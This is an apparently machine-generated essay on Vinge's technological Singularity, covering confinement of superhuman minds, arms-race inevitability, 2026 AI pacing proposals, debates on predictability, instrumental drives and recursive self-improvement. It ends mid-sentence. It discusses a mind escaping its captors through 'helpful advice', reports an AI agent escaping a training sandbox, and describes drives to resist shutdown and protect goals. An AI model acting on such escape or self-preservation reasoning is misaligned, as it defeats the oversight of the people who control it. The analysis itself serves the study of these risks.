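"Strong superhumanity" means a better kind of mind. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind. He clearly doubted that a thousand years of experience would give the dog a single human insight, though he allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired its mind first. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence was only about faster minds.

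The dog example is convincing evidence that speed cannot replace every missing ability, but weaker evidence that people are missing something comparable. Unlike dogs, people can write down what they learn and check a long argument one step at a time, so knowledge builds up over a thousand years of human thought. A fast mind of the human type might therefore achieve a great deal, perhaps even design a better type of mind. Vinge's argument requires something like this last step, because his evolutionary analogy concerns only speed and the strangest consequences he predicted depend on strong superhumanity.

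### Why the machine would be no one's tool

Vinge wrote that Good's machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. But rabbits had no part in designing people, and the engineers who design the machine might be able to choose its goals or limit what it can do. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines by physically confining them or binding them with strict rules. Vinge called this proposal Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and argued that neither safeguard would work.

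Vinge argued that a mind much faster than its captors would be hard to confine. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time. The example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on advice they do not fully understand. Masters who used only the advice they could check would be much safer but would get much less out of the prisoner.

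Vinge used the same trade-off to argue against rules. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition would lead people to choose the more dangerous machine. He regretted this conclusion and called the alternative a wonderful dream, in which a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's capabilities could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

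Vinge's argument that the machine would be ungovernable depends largely on competition between people, and not only on the machine's intelligence. He argues that competitors will not accept the sacrifices needed to keep the machine safe. If they could agree to make those sacrifices, his case against rules would be much weaker.

### What Vinge expected to happen

Vinge expected some effects to appear before the event. Machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". The technological unemployment that economists had long feared would arrive. The decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it, because they would think they were only adjusting parameters in a model that had never shown any sign of intelligence.

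Vinge thought the physical extinction of humanity was possible, but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He pointed to the different ways people treat animals. He expected that a world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, inside devices or as parts of larger minds, and that these might be the closest thing left to human beings. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might seem very human, yet have a one-sided dedication that would put a person of the 1990s in a mental hospital.

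Vinge found some hope in a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered I. J. Good proposing, though he could not trace the source. The rule was "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in it. People benefit from following the ordinary golden rule because others can return a kindness, but Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what anyone gains from being kind to inferiors.

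Even the best outcome Vinge could imagine disturbed him. In it, people became their own successors, treated those who stayed behind kindly, and lived as long as the universe allowed. He thought a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might eventually feel little in common with its original self. He also thought superhuman minds would probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and might copy parts of themselves and merge with one another.

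Vinge concluded that such a world would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that can communicate only slowly. For example, it is unclear who would be to blame for a wrong if the wrongdoer had since merged with three other people. He did not think ethics would disappear. He suggested that there might be rules for distinguishing oneself from others by how much information passes between them, and that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. He held these fairly detailed expectations even though he also thought the period would be unknowable.

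### The hope placed in improving people

Vinge had looked for a safer path in what he called intelligence amplification (IA), raising human intelligence with computers, networks or biology. He thought IA was very likely much easier to achieve than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in people. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

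He suggested projects that ordinary computer science departments could take on:

- chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers
- programs that combine human intuition with machine search
- software that helps a group think better than its members do separately
- the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought was advancing fastest of all

Some of Vinge's other proposals involved the nervous system. A direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Vinge therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes. When he reread Good's 1965 paper in 2003, he found that Good had also expected people and machines to work together as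 an intermediate step, and had proposed chess teams that mixed the two.

The intelligence-test example is less impressive than it sounds, since the tests measure unaided people. A child with a calculator can beat a mathematician at long division without being close to superhuman at mathematics. Also, as the machine improves, a human-machine team spends more of its time waiting for the person, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

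Vinge had hoped to find safety in intelligence amplification, but he did not. One early reader told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because people evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, Vinge thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than an enhanced human. In the end, he claimed only that intelligence amplification might give people more options.

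### Whether competition makes it unavoidable

Vinge admitted that the Singularity might be impossible, but wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". His argument runs as follows:

1. People can create superhuman intelligence.
2. Every advance in automation gives its owner a compelling advantage, whether economic, military or artistic.
3. Several rivals can make each advance.
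4. A law or custom against an advance cannot stop them all, so it only ensures that someone else gets there first.
5. The advances will therefore continue until someone creates superhuman intelligence.

He thought this would hold even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

Vinge's argument depends mostly on its fourth step. In an arms race, each side may prefer that everyone stop, yet refuse to stop alone. This is a good argument against a ban in a single country, but it does not cover an agreement that the parties can check and enforce, which would be easiest to reach if every government were terrified. To rule out such an agreement, Vinge would have to show that governments would cheat without being caught, or that someone beyond their reach could build the machine. A program that a few people could write on office computers would be almost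 impossible to ban, but one that needed rare chips and enormous buildings would be much easier to find.

This argument is also in tension with the claim that the machine would be no one's tool. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, the country that builds one first does not get the advantage it was competing for. A government that believed Vinge would therefore have no reason to take the last step, even without a treaty. Vinge can reply that the earlier steps bring real advantages and are safe enough, and that nobody will know which step is the last. That is plausible, but it means the race depends on ignorance as well as competition, so better ways of measuring and testing machines might weaken it.

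The five steps also set no date for the conclusion. They are consistent with a century's delay, which would matter a great deal to the people who lived through it. Vinge partly granted this. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche that small things can set off, and wrote that people have the freedom "to establish initial conditions". In his 2003 notes, he added that a transition lasting decades or more would leave much more room for planning and experiment than one lasting a few hundred hours. The worst case he could imagine was a race between two nation-states, in which decades' worth of espionage took place in the last few hours and people surrendered all control to some very destructive goal.

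### The pacing proposals of 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, one of the companies in such a race, proposed to set its pace by agreement. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had called for such limits. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the principle in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superhuman AI may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

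Part of their reasoning is close to Vinge's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Unlike Vinge, they think developers can choose to stop before that point. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

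Their best evidence is that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). So a leading developer can hold back for a while, even under pressure from rivals. The competitive disadvantage OpenAI describes also supports Vinge's second step, and Altman and Brockman themselves argue that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules.

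The proposal is unfinished as an answer to Vinge's fourth step. Constantin points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair description of an agreement with no figure and no enforcer, but it is too harsh about the idea, since even a limit that rises every year would slow developers down if someone enforced it.

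OpenAI was also still racing. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, lists an automated AI researcher among its main goals, along with ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. A company that wants everyone to slow down but will not stop alone is behaving as Vinge's argument predicts. The proposal would limit how far superhuman AI goes without forbidding anyone to create it. Even if it fully succeeded, Vinge could still be right that the event will happen, but wrong that it must be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

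OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own record on pretraining loss, a closely related measure in which a lower figure means better prediction. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

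Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but a lower capability score (137 against 149). A company could also shift its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests the model. A cap on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

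Kaplan's last drawback is similar to Vinge's argument about rules, because competition moves to whatever the rule leaves free. This counts against a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan proposed using several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wrote that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He answered with data that companies rarely share, which showed that rivals can cooperate on information, though this is much easier than giving up a lead.

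Anthropic has also made proposals about enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which include outside evaluators working inside the companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it planned to admit such evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Stopping alone looks foolish to a company that fears a rival is secretly pressing ahead, and such inspection would reduce that fear. But voluntary inspection covers only the companies that agree to it, and Vinge's argument still applies if even one capable developer refuses.

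## Whether the future beyond superhuman intelligence can be predicted

Vinge believed that nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence or foresee what would follow it. The second belief gave the Singularity its name. Most people who had argued with Vinge before 1998 doubted that machines could ever match human minds. Most of the writers who commented on the Singularity in 1998 accepted that machines could, but disputed the claim that the result would be unknowable.

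### The argument and Vinge's evidence

Vinge never set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. To forecast how a society will change, a person needs a model of whoever drives the change.
2. After the Singularity, minds far more intelligent than any human forecaster will drive it.
3. A mind cannot model one far more intelligent than itself.
4. Forecasters will therefore have to discard their models of the world after the Singularity.

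The second premise is that superhuman minds would take charge of everything that matters to people. The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the 1998 commentators, thought this far from certain. He argued that very intelligent people do not always seek power; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. He also noted that humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species, because they mostly occupy different niches. If machines left some areas of life alone, people would remain about as predictable in those areas as they are now. Vinge agreed that this was possible.

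Vinge relied on two kinds of evidence for the third premise. In *The coming technological singularity*, he reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but by 1993 even an interplanetary civilisation seemed to belong to a time after the Singularity. In his own fiction, Vinge avoided the problem by inventing a galaxy with a "Slow Zone", where technical progress runs out after a few hundred years and superhuman minds never appear.

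A novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about forecasting, since the wall may show only that superhuman minds make poor protagonists. A novel needs particular events and characters whom readers can follow, but a forecast can be much less detailed, such as a rough estimate of how much energy a civilisation will use.

Vinge also argued from a comparison with animals, which he never gave up. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

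### Three strengths of the claim

People who call the later world unpredictable may mean any of the following:

- Nobody can foresee the details. A forecaster might know that machines will do most research without knowing what they will discover.
- People can know only a little about it, such as some physical limits and a short list of ways things might turn out.
- People can know nothing about it, which is what Bostrom called Unpredictability.

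The mildest claim, that people cannot predict the future, is true of almost any period. In the July 1998 mailing-list thread *Re: The Singularity*, one participant remarked that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. The participant thought Vinge was worried about something worse, that people could not even imagine the possibilities. But people can imagine further ahead than they can predict. The participant noted that Benjamin Franklin had already thought of something like cryonics, the preservation of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

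Vinge's argument does not establish the strongest claim, because its third premise is ambiguous. If "model" means reproducing another mind's thoughts one by one, the premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, since people routinely predict their equals without being able to do this. If it means forming any reliable belief about the other mind, the conclusion would follow, but the premise is very doubtful, since a dog that cannot understand its owner's reasons for going to work still knows roughly when the owner will come home.

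Vinge himself moved between these claims. He told Kevin Kelly that things would be "completely unknowable", despite his own detailed expectations about superhuman minds.

### The 1998 exchange

The exchange that Hanson organised included written comments, Vinge's replies, and an open discussion in September 1998 on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits with technology.

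Hanson's own comment was mostly about the goldfish comparison, which he thought treated minds as if they stood in a single line, each unable to understand any mind well above it. He thought understanding depends mainly on whether a mind can handle abstract ideas at all, and then on how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything. People do have it, and they can also draw on computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Groups of people already understand things that no single member does, so a limit on what one person can understand is not a limit on what humanity can. Hanson saw the future as "a fog of possibilities", as usual, rather than a wall.

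Damien Sullivan, another commentator, argued from the theory of computation. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation a computer can, so the gap between people and superhuman machines might resemble the one between an old computer and a new one, rather than between a computer and a wristwatch. This is a good argument that people could eventually follow a superhuman mind's reasoning, but a forecast has to be made before the event. The participant who mentioned Franklin compared the problem to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. The old processor might eventually break each code, but only long after the code had gone out of use.

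In his reply, Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a person. The being would base its decisions on an enormous amount of processing it was not aware of, much as people rely on hunches they cannot explain. It would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could presumably understand the choices it faced, but not why it chose so well.

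### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, examined the comparison with animals closely. He pointed out that insects probably understand nothing at all, in the usual sense of the word. Their failure to understand people therefore does not show that people can know nothing about future minds, even if those minds are as far beyond people as people are beyond insects. For the analogy to work, it has to be about something that insects do have.

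Finney suggested that butterflies have a working model of the world, built in by evolution. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and knows when it is hungry. The question is whether this model works as well for people as for everything else the butterfly meets, and Finney thought it worked fairly well. A butterfly treats a human being as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people would like to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well living close to people, though they predict nothing about people beyond what matters to an insect.

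By the same reasoning, people might correctly predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that their concepts cover, while missing nearly all of what the minds were thinking. This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can know anything, but it is less comforting than it sounds because Finney's examples are all animals that survived. The dodo also had a working model of other animals, and it did not run away when sailors landed on Mauritius. A simple model can work for a very long time and then fail when survival depends on it. A butterfly's model also does not include a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, and people could be equally unaware of what their own models leave out.

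### Physical limits and degrees of belief

Nielsen concluded that a future is unpredictable only if people have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another. The American presidential election of 1996 was predictable by this standard, because the evidence made it very probable that Bill Clinton would defeat Bob Dole, even though nobody could be certain. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to call a world run by superhuman machines unpredictable in this sense.

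Some of Nielsen's reasons came from physics. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 two groups of researchers, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, noticed that quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown quantum states. People can therefore discover new limits on all future technology by thinking about what they already know. Nielsen also mentioned Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that mathematicians have proved no conventional computer can solve efficiently, however cleverly someone programs it.

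Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. Physical limits rule out some futures, but Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which social scientists find hard to forecast even in the present world.

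### Whether anyone could steer

Bostrom objected that if people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring it about in one way rather than another, because they could not tell which actions would make that world better. He complained that treating unpredictability as part of the Singularity's definition created "a mental block". Hanson agreed, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans of his who told others not to analyse the subject.

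This objection shows that Vinge could not consistently hold the strongest claim and also give the advice he gave. In 1993 he urged people to choose good initial conditions, and in his 1998 replies he wrote that if the transition were gradual, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death". Both remarks assume that people can know something useful in advance. The strongest claim could still be true, though that would be discouraging.

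In *Re: The Singularity* (1998), Eugene Leitl took the opposite side. He thought it dangerous to believe that anyone could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because such forecasts create a mirage of control. The danger is real, since a confident but wrong forecast can be worse than none. That is a reason to keep several possibilities in mind and to prefer reversible plans, but it doesn't justify giving up forecasting, because people still have to predict which plans they can reverse.

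In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom later answered two writers on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, in the same way. They had called predictability irrelevant and recommended, among other things, a capacity to learn from experience. Bostrom replied that learning from experience helps only if the lessons of the past will apply in the future, which is itself a prediction.

### The prediction horizon

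Anders Sandberg, who also took part in 1998, used the term "prediction horizon" for the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens, because it has become too strange. Vinge accepted this as part of what he had meant. In his later overview, Sandberg named two possible causes, rapid change and the emergence of superhuman intelligence, and said the limit was set by "our current limited knowledge and experience". A horizon in this sense depends on the observer, so it may be much closer for one person than for another, and it moves as people learn.

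Michael Lorrey, a participant in the open discussion, argued that the singularity would always be in the future, because people whose intelligence had increased would see further ahead and would still think of themselves as human. Vinge agreed that "horizon" might be the better word for someone who became superhuman. He preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, and because he doubted that someone would still be the same person after the change. He wrote that one could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but that this seems to miss how much has changed.

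Lorrey's horizon is reassuring only to people who expect to be enhanced. It leaves open how far ahead people without enhancement can predict.

### What Vinge kept, and Hanson's complaint

Vinge was willing to defend the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which he called the mild form of his view and still thought very credible. On 7 September Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found the milder phrase hard to object to, and turned to how soon and how fast the change would come.

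Nine days later, after another message from Vinge, Hanson gave up and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and speed, but he did not treat them as part of the concept, and Hanson thought he was unwilling to defend them. Meanwhile, Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, had quoted Yudkowsky as saying that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract. For a proper debate, somebody would have to turn it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. In a further message, Yudkowsky called the alternative a "basically unresolvable" battle of analogies.

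Hanson's complaint is fair, but the mild claim still has some content. Hanson expected the future to be about as hard to foresee as usual, while Vinge expected a different kind of difficulty. They could not settle this because neither had proposed a way to measure how understandable a period of progress is. Brand's *Vernor Vinge* summarises a later talk in which Vinge went beyond the mild claim, still expecting a transformation so profound that the other side of it would be "unknowable".

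### The track hypothesis

Bostrom thought that a few facts about values might reveal a great deal about the distant future. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, observed that the thesis that people can know nothing about superintelligence is itself a philosophical claim, for which somebody would have to argue. He then proposed what he called the track hypothesis, an early version of which he had posted to a mailing list as *Attractors and Values*. The reasoning runs as follows:

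1. As technology and knowledge grow, those who hold power become better able to make the world fit their desires.
2. They also become able to change those desires, for example with drugs or implanted electrodes, and they do so according to their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to want.
3. Influential agents share only a few basic higher-order desires.
4. The future therefore has only a few likely end states, or "attractors", each of which realises one of these desires as fully as physics allows.
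5. A civilisation that has started towards one of them will probably not leave the track without some major outside interference.

On this view, greater intelligence makes the outcome easier to predict. An observer who knows nothing about navigation can still be fairly sure that a very good navigator who sets out for Lisbon will get there, but has little idea where a bad one will end up.

Bostrom gave a deliberately silly example. Suppose that every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, and that whichever appears is zealous enough to take over the world. It secures its position with electrodes in its followers' brains, then turns as much of the universe as it can into enormous spinning prayer wheels with its god's name on them. Someone who knew all this could describe the far future surprisingly well without knowing which god the wheels would praise. Bostrom's more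 serious candidates for the end state included the greatest possible pleasure, the average of present people's higher-order desires, deep spiritual experience, and maximal reproduction. He also listed annihilation, which could happen whether or not anyone wants it.

The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a similar mixture of knowledge and ignorance in the nineteenth century. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his account of "singular points", where a tiny deviation decides which of two valleys a traveller will descend into. Maxwell concluded that prediction becomes impossible at such points, but the traveller still knows that there are two valleys. Bostrom's hypothesis offers this kind of knowledge.

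The hypothesis is useful for prediction only if the values of the first superintelligence are known beforehand. Bostrom (1997) wrote in *Re: After the Singularity* that the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that first built one could determine everything afterwards in a growing region around the Earth. In 1998 he argued that a superintelligence would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would have no reason to change its most basic values later. In his view, people could build one whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but it is hard to see why they would want to.

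The obvious difficulty is that engineers might make a serious mistake. If they cannot reliably give a machine the values they intend, its values might be almost anything, and a short list of human desires is little help in predicting where it will end up. Yudkowsky at the time instead expected superintelligent minds to work out what was objectively good and act on it, so that their makers' preferences would hardly matter. Forecasts based on Bostrom's view and on Yudkowsky's would have little in common, and in 1998 neither could be tested, because no such machine existed.

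Bostrom showed that one can reason about such a mind without being as intelligent. He imagined a machine that knew everything about itself and could change anything about itself, and whose makers tried to motivate it by promising it pleasure for solving a physics problem. The machine would realise that it could turn on the pleasure directly, at full strength and for as long as it liked, and would lose interest in physics. A machine that wanted the problem solved, rather than the pleasure, would have no such reason to alter itself. Bostrom concluded that no stable machine of this kind could have its own pleasure as its goal. The argument assumes only that the machine would notice an easy shortcut, so it doesn't depend on understanding the machine's cleverer thoughts.

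Bostrom's boldest forecast was that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Yet in the 1997 essay he had written that there might be a sound reason against such expansion, which every superintelligence would discover and no human had thought of. This possibility is the best argument for a modest version of Vinge's view. A forecaster may know what a mind wants and still be wrong about what it will do, because the mind may know something relevant that the forecaster does not.

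### Forecasts from competition

Other forecasts avoid the problem by not modelling any mind. Bostrom noted in 1998 that if many independent superhuman agents were competing, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. Finney thought Hanson's arguments from selection might be like the simple but reliable conclusions an ant could reach about people.

Hanson had given an example in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he predicted the wages of software copies of human brains without needing to know what the copies would think. Copying a program is cheap. If copies can do paid work, their owners, or the copies themselves, gain by making more as long as each copy earns more than it costs to run. The number of copies grows, and wages fall until they are close to the cost of running a copy. Most copies may find this regrettable, but a minority willing to multiply is enough to bring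 it about.

Such arguments weaken Vinge's first premise, that a forecaster needs a model of whoever drives the change. Doctors can predict that bacteria will become resistant to a widely used antibiotic even though bacteria have no plans. But selection requires many competitors that vary and pass on their traits. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent agents after the Singularity. A single dominant mind, or a group that had agreed not to compete, could ignore selection pressure. Yudkowsky asked in 1998 whether there would even be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one distinct agent. A forecaster who relies on economics has to answer these questions first, by other means.

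### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky used chess to explain why a person cannot predict the actions of a more intelligent mind, and later to explain what the person can predict. He used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for becoming less sure of a mind's exact actions, but more sure of the result, as its intelligence increases.

Suppose an amateur watches a grandmaster with an Elo rating of 2,700 play a club player rated 1,900, and can guess the grandmaster's next move about half the time. If the game lasts forty moves and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all of the grandmaster's moves is about one in a trillion. But the amateur can be nearly certain that the grandmaster will win, because an 800-point rating difference implies that the stronger player should score about 99% of the available points over many such games.

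Yudkowsky explained that someone can be sure of the outcome while unsure of each step because an intelligent player is unpredictable in a different way from a random one. Suppose the amateur wrote down a probability for each move the grandmaster might make, and a machine then chose its moves at random with those probabilities. The amateur would be just as uncertain about the machine's next move as about the grandmaster's, but the machine would blunder every few moves and probably lose to the club player. The amateur can predict that the grandmaster will win by knowing what the grandmaster is trying to achieve and how good the grandmaster is at achieving it, rather than by guessing individual moves.

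This corrects Vinge's argument by keeping the premise that a lesser mind cannot reproduce a greater one's thoughts, without concluding that the lesser mind must give up all its forecasts. Vinge had touched on a similar point in 1998, when he remarked that people had trusted their lives to animals whose behaviour they could not fully predict.

Chess is an easy case, however. The rules define what counts as winning, both players want to win, and the amateur can judge how strong they are from thousands of past games. These conditions may not hold for a new kind of mind. Greater ability also helps only where it can change the outcome. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player cannot beat a careful child, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. To apply Yudkowsky's reasoning to a superintelligence, a forecaster has to know its goal and whether the world permits that goal.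 Nielsen's physical limits help with the second question, but the goal itself is harder to determine.

### Goals that serve most other goals

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way to predict an AI system's behaviour without knowing its final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he asked what could go wrong with a robot built only to play chess. If it is intelligent enough to plan, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better, and to protect its goal, because it would win less chess if someone changed that goal to playing draughts. Nobody has to program these tendencies into the robot. Omohundro called them "drives" and expected them to appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

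Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means. He argued that a wide range of final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, including self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Forecasters could already base predictions on what competent designers built a system to do, or on the human motives that a mind copied from a human brain may inherit. Bostrom's argument gave them a third basis, which is to ask what almost any agent would find useful, and they can use it when the other two don't help. He warned that a superintelligence's actions could still be hard to predict, because it might gather resources in ways nobody had thought of.

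The main objection is that a thing can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. Taking over a power station might help a machine that translates novels, but asking for more electricity would be easier, and a machine whose only goal is to finish one chapter tonight would have little use for a power station. Omohundro's robot behaves as it does because its goal is open-ended and it considers every possible means. Designers might limit a machine's goals or the means it considers, and they do not choose its goals at random. The share of possible goals for which resources are useful therefore does not give the probability that a real machine will seize resources.

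In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test part of the thesis, assuming that an agent's desires were chosen at random. He found that rational agents would tend to favour choices that left less to chance, kept their desires unchanged and gave them more options later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list. This weaker version of the thesis supports the forecast that if a capable machine has an open-ended goal and few restraints, it will probably resist interference. It does not establish how many machines will meet those conditions.

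### Popper's argument

Long before Vinge, the philosopher Karl Popper had argued that the future of society is unpredictable for a reason that has nothing to do with superhuman minds. He summarised the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
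3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is nearly a matter of logic, because someone who could state today what scientists will discover in fifty years would already have made the discovery. A forecaster who described the theory of relativity in detail in 1850 would have discovered it before Einstein. Popper claimed to prove that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results by scientific methods.

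Popper allowed that economists and others could predict what would happen under stated conditions. He ruled out only forecasts of developments that depend on new knowledge. Even with such developments, one can often predict that people will solve a problem without knowing how they will do it, as Yudkowsky's spectator predicts a win without knowing the moves. In *What if we succeed*, Sandberg made a similar distinction for forecasts about AI. He thought predictability was good within an era and "lousy" between eras, and that fields that depend mainly on ideas are inherently unpredictable.

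If Popper was right that no one can know their own discoveries in advance, forecasters faced a prediction horizon before anyone built a computer, and superhuman minds will face one too. His argument gives no reason to expect prediction to become suddenly impossible when machines overtake people. Superhuman intelligence would still make prediction harder in several ways.

One difference is speed. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, a forecast that used to stay useful for decades might be out of date within months. Another is that the ignorance Popper described is temporary. People could not have described relativity in 1850, but physicists understood it soon after Einstein published it, and could then adjust their plans. If machines produced ideas that no human could follow, people might remain ignorant even after the discovery. This is the most defensible meaning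 of Vinge's "qualitatively less understandable", and it depends on whether a person with time and a good explanation can understand anything that a greater mind can, which he and Hanson left open.

The last difference concerns motives. Bostrom observed in his 1997 essay that conventional forecasters treat human nature as fixed while tools, wealth and culture change. This assumption has helped them a good deal. For example, someone in 1900 who knew nothing of antibiotics could safely assume that parents in 2000 would pay for medicines that kept their children alive. Forecasters can't make a similar assumption about a new kind of mind, because what it wants will depend on how somebody builds it.

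## The mathematics of machines that speed up their own improvement

Good and Vinge described machines that design better machines, but neither wrote an equation for the process. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning theory, did so in 1985. Such an equation requires assumptions about how much each improvement adds and how long it takes. These assumptions determine whether growth merely becomes very fast or becomes infinite in a finite time.

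### Solomonoff's loop

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that computing gets cheaper at a rate that depends on how many computer scientists are working on it. Once machines can do that work, cheaper computing makes more artificial computer scientists affordable, and they make computing cheaper still.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simplified version in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months.

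| Doubling | Chip speed | Wait | Years elapsed | Years elapsed if no wait can be under three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 months | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.5 weeks | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes | just under 4 | 7.75 |

Without the three-month minimum, each wait is half the one before, so there is a vertical limit at year 4.

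The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that no doubling needs more research than the one before and that only thinking takes time. For the twentieth doubling, the researchers would have two minutes to invent a chip and have it manufactured and installed.

Solomonoff's own model is slower and includes money. It has two equations:

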